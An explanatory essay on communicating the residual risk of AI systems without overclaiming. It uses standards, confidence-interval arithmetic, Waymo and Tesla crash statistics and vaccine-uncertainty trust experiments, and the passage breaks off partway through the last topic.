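# Communicating the residual risk of deployed AI without overclaiming safety

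## Residual risk, safety claims and overclaiming

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after a developer has applied its safety measures. Every AI system in use carries some, and the developer has to tell users, buyers and regulators something about it. Suppose a company sells software that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the medical note. If the company writes only "our system is safe", a doctor has nothing to plan with and may well hear a promise that harmful errors don't happen. She could plan around a more specific statement: "Reviewers checked 100,000 notes that version 3.1 drafted in general-practice clinics, and found 20 with an error that could have harmed the patient. For notes like these, the true rate probably lies between 12 and 31 per 100,000." She learns from it that harmful errors happen, roughly how often, and that the figure comes from clinics, not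 hospital wards.

Both are safety claims, meaning any statement, number, product name or image that indicates how safe a system is. A safety claim is an overclaim when it leads its audience to expect less risk, a wider scope or more certainty than the evidence supports. In a calibrated statement, the stated risk, scope and certainty match the evidence. Since overclaiming depends on what the audience comes to expect, a developer can overclaim without saying anything false.

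### Residual risk in safety engineering

The vocabulary is older than the current AI industry. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international bodies for technical standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. So an engineer who calls a product safe means that its residual risk is below some threshold, not that it is zero.

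ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, turns these definitions into a procedure for medical devices, including software. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces it, and compares what remains with its own criteria, since the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer then weighs all the residual risks together against the device's benefits. If the total is too high, the manufacturer must add protections, change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it, according to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, a commentary from the British standards body BSI.

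If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still inform users of the significant residual risks. The foreword to AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, makes explicit that disclosure comes after the overall risk has been judged acceptable. Telling people about a risk is no substitute for reducing it. European Union law on medical devices goes further and requires manufacturers to inform users of "any" residual risks, as BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* points out.

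The official guidance on applying the standard, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), includes sample disclosures. In the sample for lithotripsy, a procedure that breaks up kidney stones, about 10% of patients have blood in their urine or feel pain as the fragments pass, and about 2% get a urinary infection. The sample for MRI scanners is less detailed, mentioning only that some patients can experience claustrophobia. The guidance separates disclosures like these, which describe a risk, from "information for safety", which tells users what to do or avoid, for example not to remove the cover or reuse the syringe. By that distinction, the familiar advice to double-check an AI system's answers does not disclose residual risk, because it tells users what to do but not how often the answers are wrong.

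### Why nobody can show that the risk is zero

For simple hardware, an engineer can sometimes estimate a small risk by multiplying probabilities. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives the example of an insulated wire under the cover of a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1). If these events are independent, the chance that somebody is exposed to a live wire is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that this exposure is fatal is 0.001, which leaves a risk of death of 1 in 100 million.

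Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random and at rates engineers have measured, whereas software fails because of its design. Design mistakes have no such rate to look up. The guidance therefore lists software failure among the events whose probability is hard to estimate. In such cases, it advises manufacturers to give a broad range or an upper limit for the probability or, if they can't do that either, to judge the risk by its severity alone.

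*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes several additional difficulties with systems that learn from data. A system can learn to do something other than what its developer intended. Developers can inspect every connection in a neural network and still not know why it produced a given answer. Customers adapt general-purpose systems to tasks that the developers did not anticipate. Many products may also use the same underlying model, so a single flaw can affect a great many people.

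Some of this is true of any complicated technology, including bridges. For any technology, a finite run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and more tests lower that bound but never bring it to zero. The problem seems worse for AI because the bound applies only to cases like those tested, and with a learned system it can be very hard to tell which new cases are similar in the way that matters.

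### The parts of a complete claim

A complete safety claim has seven parts. The imaginary company's longer statement supplies six of them.

| Part | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The bad outcome and its severity | An error that could have harmed the patient |
| System version | The release that produced the evidence | Version 3.1 |
| Setting | The place, users and task | Appointments in general-practice clinics |
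| Exposure | The amount of use over which someone counted harms | 100,000 notes |
| Rate | Harms per unit of exposure | 20 per 100,000 notes |
| Comparator | What the system is measured against | Missing; it could be notes that doctors in the same clinics write themselves |
| Uncertainty | The true rates that are compatible with the count (a confidence interval) | 12 to 31 per 100,000 notes |

Harm has to come first because different harms can't meaningfully be added together. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance warns against summing individual risks because they differ in severity and in how well anyone knows their probability. A single "safety score" for a chatbot would have the same problem.

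The choice of exposure changes how large a risk seems. Twenty harmful errors per 100,000 notes sounds remote, but it means one harmful error about every 200 working days for a doctor who sees 25 patients a day, and one about every four days for a group of 50 such doctors. All three figures are correct, and a careful developer would probably give two of them.

A count also describes only the version that produced it. After an update, the developer needs a reason to think that nothing relevant has changed before using the old count as evidence about the new version.

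The setting is the hardest part of a safety claim to specify for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf proposed that AI developers adopt a practice from automated driving and write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is designed for. She argued in 2023 that without one, the risk of general-purpose models was intractable to evaluate because they had too many possible applications. Developers can still measure performance in a single application, for example by having a general model draft medical notes and counting the errors. But she is right about the overall risk, because that error rate supports a claim only about medical notes, and no collection of such rates shows that the model is safe.

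### How a claim overreaches

The most common temptation is to present an absence of evidence as evidence of safety. Suppose the company had checked only 1,000 notes, found nothing harmful, and advertised "no known harmful errors". If the true rate were 20 harmful errors per 100,000 notes, a batch of 1,000 would contain none about 82% of the time. At five times that rate, it would still contain none about 37% of the time. The company could also have made the same claim without checking any notes.

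A sound result can also mislead when it is applied in a different setting. Kaas and Habli imagine a system that predicts when a patient is ready for extubation, the removal of a breathing tube. Its developer trains it on patients at a London hospital, and a Tokyo hospital then installs it. If the Tokyo patients do not resemble the London ones, the system may systematically classify patients as ready when they are not, even though the London figures remain accurate.

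Comparing an AI system with people can make the system look safer than it is when the two do different work. If the software drafts notes for routine check-ups while doctors write up the emergencies, the claim that it makes "a third of the errors that doctors make" may only mean that check-ups are easier to write up.

False precision is a less serious form of overclaiming, but a common one. The company could report its 20 errors as "99.98% safe", but the evidence is compatible with anything from 99.969% to 99.988%, and the slogan omits the setting and the kind of harm. Where the data are poor, the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends an expert's judgment in words over a number with high uncertainty, because the number implies more knowledge than anyone has.

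Product names and images can imply more safety than the accompanying text supports. ISO/IEC recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" over "safe floor-covering" because people are likely to take "safe" as an assurance of freedom from risk. If a company called its note-writing software "ZeroError" but told doctors in the manual to check every draft, it would be making two incompatible safety claims, and the one in the name would be far more prominent.

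### Fallible knowledge and Grice's maxims

Kaas and Habli argue that a developer can know whether a system is acceptably safe, and not just have an opinion about it, even if certainty is out of reach. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. (In the most recent international vocabulary for such arguments, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a claim is likewise something that argument and evidence must support.) Setting the threshold for "acceptably safe" is a value judgment, but once it is set, whether the system meets it is a question of fact. A person can know the answer by reaching it through a reliable process, such as reading and understanding good test results. This knowledge is fallible, since new facts can defeat the claim, for instance when untrained staff start to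 use the system.

Kaas and Habli use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation both to shape a conversation about safety and to grade it. Grice held that conversation works because speakers cooperate, and he grouped the maxims under four headings: quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more), quality (do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Kaas and Habli put most weight on relevance to the particular listener. A developer can tell a colleague that the extubation system scored 0.94 on a standard accuracy measure, but would need to explain to a clinician what the measure is and what it has to do with patients.

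The maxims look well suited to catching overclaims, but statements that are true but selective are harder to catch, as two of Kaas and Habli's own invented dialogues illustrate. In one, a clinician asks which patient features the extubation system uses. The developer answers that it uses primarily those a clinician would expect, such as level of sedation and mode of ventilation. Kaas and Habli consider this sufficient and warn that more detail might be irrelevant. They suggest the developer could have added that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. In a later dialogue, a regulator asks why ethnicity, gender and age are among the inputs. The developer replies that they were in the training data and stayed in, and that their measured importance is near zero.

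The word "primarily" made the answer true, but the clinician never learned that ethnicity was an input. The optional extra detail would have been false, or at best a loose way of saying "near zero". A clinician deciding whether to rely on the system for patients from a minority group would plausibly have wanted to know that ethnicity was used. If so, the answer fails the maxim of quantity.

That verdict depends on who decides how much information is "required". Kaas and Habli assume that the safety claim is true, and they treat the best exchange as the one that most efficiently persuades the listener to accept it. By that standard, leaving out an awkward fact can seem efficient. The assumption also conflicts with their own argument, because a developer whose knowledge is fallible cannot simply assume that the claim is true. The listener's decision is a better measure of what is required.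 Leaving out a fact is an overclaim if knowing it would change the risk, scope or certainty that the listener expects.

Kaas and Habli's model answer to a patient has a related weakness. When the patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will be right, the clinician says that there are always risks, that the machine only assists her and agrees with her clinical judgment, and that she is confident it will predict correctly. Kaas and Habli approve of this answer for a patient without technical training, but it gives no figure for how often the system is right and no evidence the patient could use to weigh the clinician's confidence. The lithotripsy disclosure shows that one plain sentence can give a lay patient a number.

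All these cases involve a gap between what a speaker literally says and what the audience takes away. Grice's explanation is that listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, so they fill in whatever would make the remark worth making. "Our trials produced no injuries" literally describes only the trials, but most people will also infer that the trials were big enough to produce injuries if the product were dangerous, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention them. A developer is responsible for that inference too, at least where it could have foreseen it. Advertising law takes a similar approach when it considers the "net impression" of a message.

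Underclaiming, the opposite error, leads an audience to expect more risk, a narrower scope or less certainty than the evidence supports. It misinforms people as much as overclaiming does, even when it looks like modesty. Suppose that doctors in the imaginary clinics made 60 harmful errors per 100,000 when writing their own notes, and the software made 20. If the company knew this but said only "drafts may contain dangerous errors, do not rely on them", some doctors would go back to writing their own notes and make more harmful errors. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance also notes that too many warnings can confuse users and reduce the effect of each one. A blanket notice that "AI can make mistakes" fits an error rate of one in ten as well as one in a million, so it is an underclaim for a nervous user of a reliable system and an overclaim for a trusting user of a poor one.

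On Kaas and Habli's account, even if nobody can be certain that a system is safe, it doesn't follow that nobody knows anything about how safe it is. Drawing that inference is also a form of underclaiming, a philosophical one. A developer with 100,000 checked notes can say that it knows a good deal about the system's safety and that it could still turn out to be wrong.

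## What crash and error counts can support

The imaginary note-writing company found 20 harmful errors in 100,000 notes and estimated that the true rate was between 12 and 31 per 100,000. That range, rather than the observed rate of 20 per 100,000, determines how much the company can honestly claim.

### From a count to an interval

If harms happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given exposure follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. At a true rate of 31 per 100,000, a review of 100,000 notes would find 20 errors or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of just over 12, it would find 20 or more about 2.5% of the time. Any rate outside those limits would make the observed count a surprise, and the rates between them form the 95% confidence interval. (Strictly, the 95% belongs to the method: over many repetitions, at least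 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true rate.)

| Harms counted | 95% interval for the expected count | As a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 0.61 to 1.5 |
| 64 | 49.3 to 81.7 | 0.77 to 1.3 |
| 400 | 362 to 441 | 0.90 to 1.1 |

The table has no column for exposure because more exposure improves relative precision only by producing more harms. For counts above 20 or so, the margin is roughly two divided by the square root of the count. A developer needs four times as many harms to halve it, which normally means four times as much use. Safe systems therefore take longer than dangerous ones to measure to the same relative precision.

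An interval of this kind accounts only for chance variation. It is too narrow if the errors were not independent, as when one software fault spoils 15 notes in a single clinic in one afternoon. If the reviewers missed half the errors, the interval is centred on too low an error rate.

### A record with no harms

Let p be the chance of harm in one trial and n the number of trials. The chance of getting through all n without harm is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

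(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A company that checks 1,000 notes and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. That is 300 per 100,000, or 15 times the rate in the larger review.

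Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the 3 would become 4.7 and the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

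RAND's figures apply to deaths, and to self-driving fleets about as safe as human drivers. Road data can still be useful for other comparisons, because less severe crashes are far more common than deaths and large differences in safety show up much sooner than small ones.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

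Deciding what to count as a crash was the hard part. Companies must report automated vehicles' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and until mid-2025 they had to report almost any contact. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report less, and more than half of American crashes never reach the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted "maybe" as yes. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, incidents that were not really crashes, and two incomplete reports. Of the remaining 736, they judged that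 159 might have been police-reportable. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures leave out freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet run. At the human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced 203 crashes, so the actual count was 68% lower.

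The human count is large enough that its random error is negligible, so the interval can treat the human rate as fixed. From the table, 64 crashes are compatible with an expected count of 49.3 to 81.7. Dividing by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate. The researchers' interval is almost identical.

The threshold for counting a crash can by itself reverse the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads in the database gives 7.4 per million miles, about 80% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure about gives 0.5 per million, 88% below it. A headline that divides raw crash reports by miles is therefore close to worthless. The study's conclusion is more robust than this range suggests, because Waymo would match the human rate only if the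 researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside as too minor. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of those they had not.

Waymo also did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human population did, but correcting for this barely changes the result. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and a reduction of 67%.

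The results for single cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes in 16 million miles, which is 35% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 4% to 58% below. In Austin, it had two crashes in 555,000 miles, about 4% worse than people. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over that distance, so two was the closest whole number to the human rate. One crash fewer or more would have changed the result to 48% better or 55% worse. The interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Two crashes are too few to show that driverless cars are no safer, and a critic who cited Austin as evidence of that would be making the same mistake as a company that advertised 1,000 clean notes.

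The cyclist data have the same problem. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 2.5, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69. A finding of 68% fewer crashes overall doesn't show whether the cars have fewer crashes with cyclists.

Nor does it say much about deaths. No driverless Waymo was in a fatal crash during the study. But human drivers were in only 4,895 of them, which is 2.2 per 100 million miles, and at that rate a fleet covering Waymo's distance would have a clean record about a third of the time. By the rule of three, the upper limit for Waymo is 6 per 100 million. "Fifty million miles without a fatal crash" would have been a true statement, and it is compatible with cars nearly three times as deadly as human drivers. Ruling out a rate above the human one would have taken about 136 million clean miles. (That is half of RAND's figure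 because the benchmark here counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, and covers only urban roads without freeways.)

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey limited his claim to what the crash count supports, saying that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The researchers also warn that the result may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo has yet to start. They could not have tested whether it applies to other companies. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a comparable rate.

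### Waymo's own figures

According to the running totals on Waymo's website, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Waymo calculated that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had on the same miles, 83% fewer that set off an airbag, and 92% fewer that involved a serious injury or a death. The 92% figure is based on the fewest crashes, about 3 against an expected 38, but these counts are still enough to exclude a reduction smaller than about 77%.

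Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. It also reweights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For both its taxis and human drivers, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high as it is relative to the human rate.

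The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly the same as Waymo's result, but the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.90 for human drivers, while the IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.51. Waymo counts minor alleged injuries that a person might never report to the police, then scales up the human rate to match. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 7.47 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS one is 1.28. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets it serves. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer there, but it also depends more on modelling. It is reassuring that two such different methods give almost the same overall ratio, and this is a reason to quote the ratio rather than the absolute rates.

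Critics can raise four main objections to Waymo's numbers, and the company has a reply to each.

The published comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyze and plans to report them separately. That is reasonable as long as nobody quotes the 82% as a figure for all driving. Speed could matter within cities too. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to interpret this difference. Waymo's reweighting adjusts for location but not for time of day, because it lacks human mileage data by time of day.

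The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that a national figure may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.90 to about 2.65 per million, and Waymo's reduction is still 73%, down from 82%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and gives an 83% reduction.

Software changes are a more serious problem. The totals pool every release since the service began, but a count describes only the versions that produced it. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would leave each part too small to analyze, and that it tests each release separately before deployment. These points are reasonable, and roughly 70% of the miles do date from 2025. But a pooled average can hide a faulty release. If one doubled the rate of injury crashes for two million miles, it would add one or two crashes to a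 total of about 120, too few to notice. Any claim about this month's software therefore has to rest on the pre-release tests, because the running totals support only claims about Waymo's overall record.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its researchers instead simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a computer would make, because the researchers drew every scenario from human crashes.

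### Tesla's "seven times farther"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, only partly automates driving. It steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must keep watching. The name was at issue in a California ruling on deceptive marketing. Tesla's finance chief said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of its board repeated the claim that November. After Tesla changed its method, its figure became seven times farther between crashes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, showed shareholders a chart that put this as "85% less crashes".

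Driving seven times farther between crashes is the same claim as having 85% fewer crashes per mile, since one-seventh of the crashes is about 86% fewer. But an increase from seven to ten times farther sounds larger than the equivalent change from 86% to 90% fewer crashes. Waymo reports crashes per mile for this reason, following a checklist that researchers drew up for such studies.

Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten of them said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. They raised several objections, some much stronger than others.

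The largest known error is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with a national rate for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many cars need towing after crashes too mild to trigger an airbag. The federal data also recorded airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, did so for Reuters, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Tesla still uses the mismatched comparison for its sevenfold figure. If the mismatch inflates that figure to the same degree, the corrected advantage would be a little over twofold.

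Benedetti cautioned that even the threefold figure did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison had other flaws. One is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that a comparison with old cars is irrelevant to a buyer choosing between new ones, or to an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on. He is right. Insurance data that Waymo cites give a rough idea of how much the age of the cars matters. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven cars in general and 86% fewer than recent models. For injury claims, the figures were 92% and 90%. By that measure, recent models have roughly 14% to 20% fewer claims than the average car. Age alone would then account for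 a modest part of Tesla's advantage, much less than the airbag error, although liability claims are an imperfect stand-in for airbag crashes.

The effect of the road mix is harder to estimate. Until November 2025, Tesla pooled FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, where cars cover many miles with few crashes. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the figures, which was an improvement, but drivers still use FSD mostly on highways. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the non-highway share of miles in Tesla's data rose from 36% in its November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, and that Tesla now advertises nine times fewer major collisions.

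Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that a dangerous maneuver can make a driver take over just before impact. They add that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's data connection, which a severe crash can destroy, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go unrecorded. The size of both effects is unknown because Tesla keeps the underlying data secret. A 30-second window would also include some crashes unrelated to the software.

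The most serious problem with Tesla's crash figures, which would remain even if Tesla fixed all the others, is that FSD never drives alone. The figures compare people driving with FSD to people driving without it. The driver catches some of the software's mistakes and chooses when to use it. Research shows that drivers tend to avoid such systems in complicated traffic, so people drive more of the difficult miles without them. A low crash rate for the driver and software together can't show how the software would do without the driver. Yet Musk told shareholders, while discussing these statistics, that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive. To learn whether FSD helps a supervising driver, Tesla would have to compare the same car models on similar roads with the system on and off.

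Tesla also says FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year. That calculation assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The estimate therefore has every problem described above. It also uses a ratio for airbag crashes to estimate deaths, which Tesla's published totals do not measure.

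Tesla has given these statistics to regulators as well as customers. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) draws on correspondence that reporters obtained through public records requests. In November 2024 Tesla sent the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". In April 2026, soon after RDW approved the system, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides with the claims of seven times farther and 32,000 lives.

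RDW told Reuters that it runs its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that after about 18 months of testing, RDW concluded that FSD can contribute to road safety when drivers use it correctly. The Swedish agency said it looks beyond headline figures. So there is no evidence that the statistics led to the Dutch approval, and the approval does not show that the statistics are sound. The statistics have had some influence elsewhere, as Tesla owners quoted them in letters urging Norwegian regulators to approve the system.

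Tesla has not publicly defended its method against these criticisms. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions in May 2026 or to further requests in June, and that NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the senators' letter. None of this shows that FSD is dangerous, but the published figures don't establish whether it makes a driver safer, less safe or neither.

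Tesla's critics can also overstate what crash counts show. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles at Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. That rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for human drivers in Austin, who have one police-reported crash every 287,000 miles, because the robotaxi crashes were reported under rules that capture more minor incidents than police reports do. In the IIHS sample, only 19% of Austin's robotaxi reports described something a person would have reported. If the same share held for Tesla, two or three of the 14 would count, and its rate would be about the same as that of human drivers. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold just before the service began. Until someone reads the reports, the count isn't enough to claim that the robotaxis are five times worse than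 human drivers, or that they are as good.

### What a fleet average hides

A fleet's average risk can fall while the remaining risk shifts to different people. Waymo's own breakdown suggests that the mix of crashes has changed. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark but only 44% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, so rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about 15% for human drivers. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. This risk falls on robotaxi passengers and the occupants of the cars behind them. Pedestrians and cyclists seem to have benefited greatly, with 5 injury crashes against an expected 66 for pedestrians and 7 against 46 for cyclists. The cyclist figure largely answers the question that three crashes in the IIHS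 study could not.

Thirty-one of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may also be a real benefit to the population. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. The similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

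Crash rates per mile also don't account for changes in the number of miles driven. If robotaxis add traffic, total harm can rise even as the rate falls. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, Waymo reduces total injury crashes as long as it drives no more than about five miles for each human-driven mile it replaces. Waymo's claim that it would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes does not follow from this arithmetic. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey removes no human-driven miles, so it adds some crash risk however good the software is.

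Crash counts leave out some failures. Former Tesla employees who reviewed video from customers' cars told Reuters that FSD had nearly hit children and failed to stop for school buses. Reuters did not see the clips, and the employees saw only the footage managers assigned to them, so their accounts are evidence that such failures happen but not of how often. A near miss that ends with the driver grabbing the wheel does not add to the crash rate, but it may be the most informative event for a company that hopes to remove the driver. The senators want NHTSA to collect reports of such incidents, along with mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim.

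The human average is also a lenient standard, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not make a fleet "safe", and Waymo says that its crash statistics cannot establish whether its cars are safe enough. A sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want to know how it compares with her own driving. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute is to judge who caused each crash. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, about one for every five million miles. They had no matching figure for careful human drivers, and one can't be calculated from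 the police reports used for the human benchmark.

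## Experiments on trust when bad news follows a confident statement

A developer that publishes a harm rate will sometimes have to revise it upwards. Suppose the note-writing company announced 20 harmful errors per 100,000 notes but left out the interval of 12 to 31, and a much larger review later showed a rate of 30. That rate is within the original interval, but a doctor who heard only "20" could reasonably feel misled. Psychologists have tested whether speakers who admit uncertainty at the start keep more trust afterwards. Most of the good evidence comes from announcements about Covid vaccines, not AI.

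The most useful experiments have two stages. Researchers first randomly assign people to hear a confident or an uncertain version of the same announcement. They then tell everyone that things are worse than the announcement suggested. Measuring attitudes after each stage lets researchers separate the immediate drawback of admitting uncertainty from any later benefit.

### Two vaccine announcements

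Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran an experiment with 328 British adults in November 2020, before most people knew how well the first vaccines worked. Participants imagined a public health official announcing a vaccine on the news. In the confident version, the official said "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective" and promised that it would significantly reduce infections and let the government lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the official gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and said only that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that, a week later, the most reliable research suggested the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

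After the announcement, both groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to get the vaccine, although the researchers had expected the uncertain version to do worse at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The gap was d = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55), where d is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. This is a modest effect, meaning that a random person from the uncertain group would trust the official more than a random person from the confident group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

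Willingness to get the vaccine also fell further in the confident group. But the gap between the groups after the bad news was smaller than the gap in trust (d = 0.20), and it could have been due to chance.

The uncertain announcement gave a range and a reason for it, and used more cautious wording throughout, while the confident one made firmer promises about infections and restrictions. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

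In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns isolated the effect of giving a range. In December 2020, they surveyed 2,165 UK residents about a hypothetical vaccine, using statements attributed to its manufacturer. Some participants read that the vaccine was 90% effective. Others read the same figure with an interval of 83% to 97%, and a third group also read why the estimate could not be exact. In a parallel version about safety, the manufacturer reported serious side effects in 2 out of 10,000 people, with or without an interval of 1 to 6. Later in the survey, the manufacturer updated its results to the worst value in the interval, either 83% effectiveness or serious side effects in 6 out of 10,000 people.

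At first, giving the interval did not reduce willingness to get the vaccine in either version. The only detectable drawback was that people who read the interval for side effects with its explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects could appear later.

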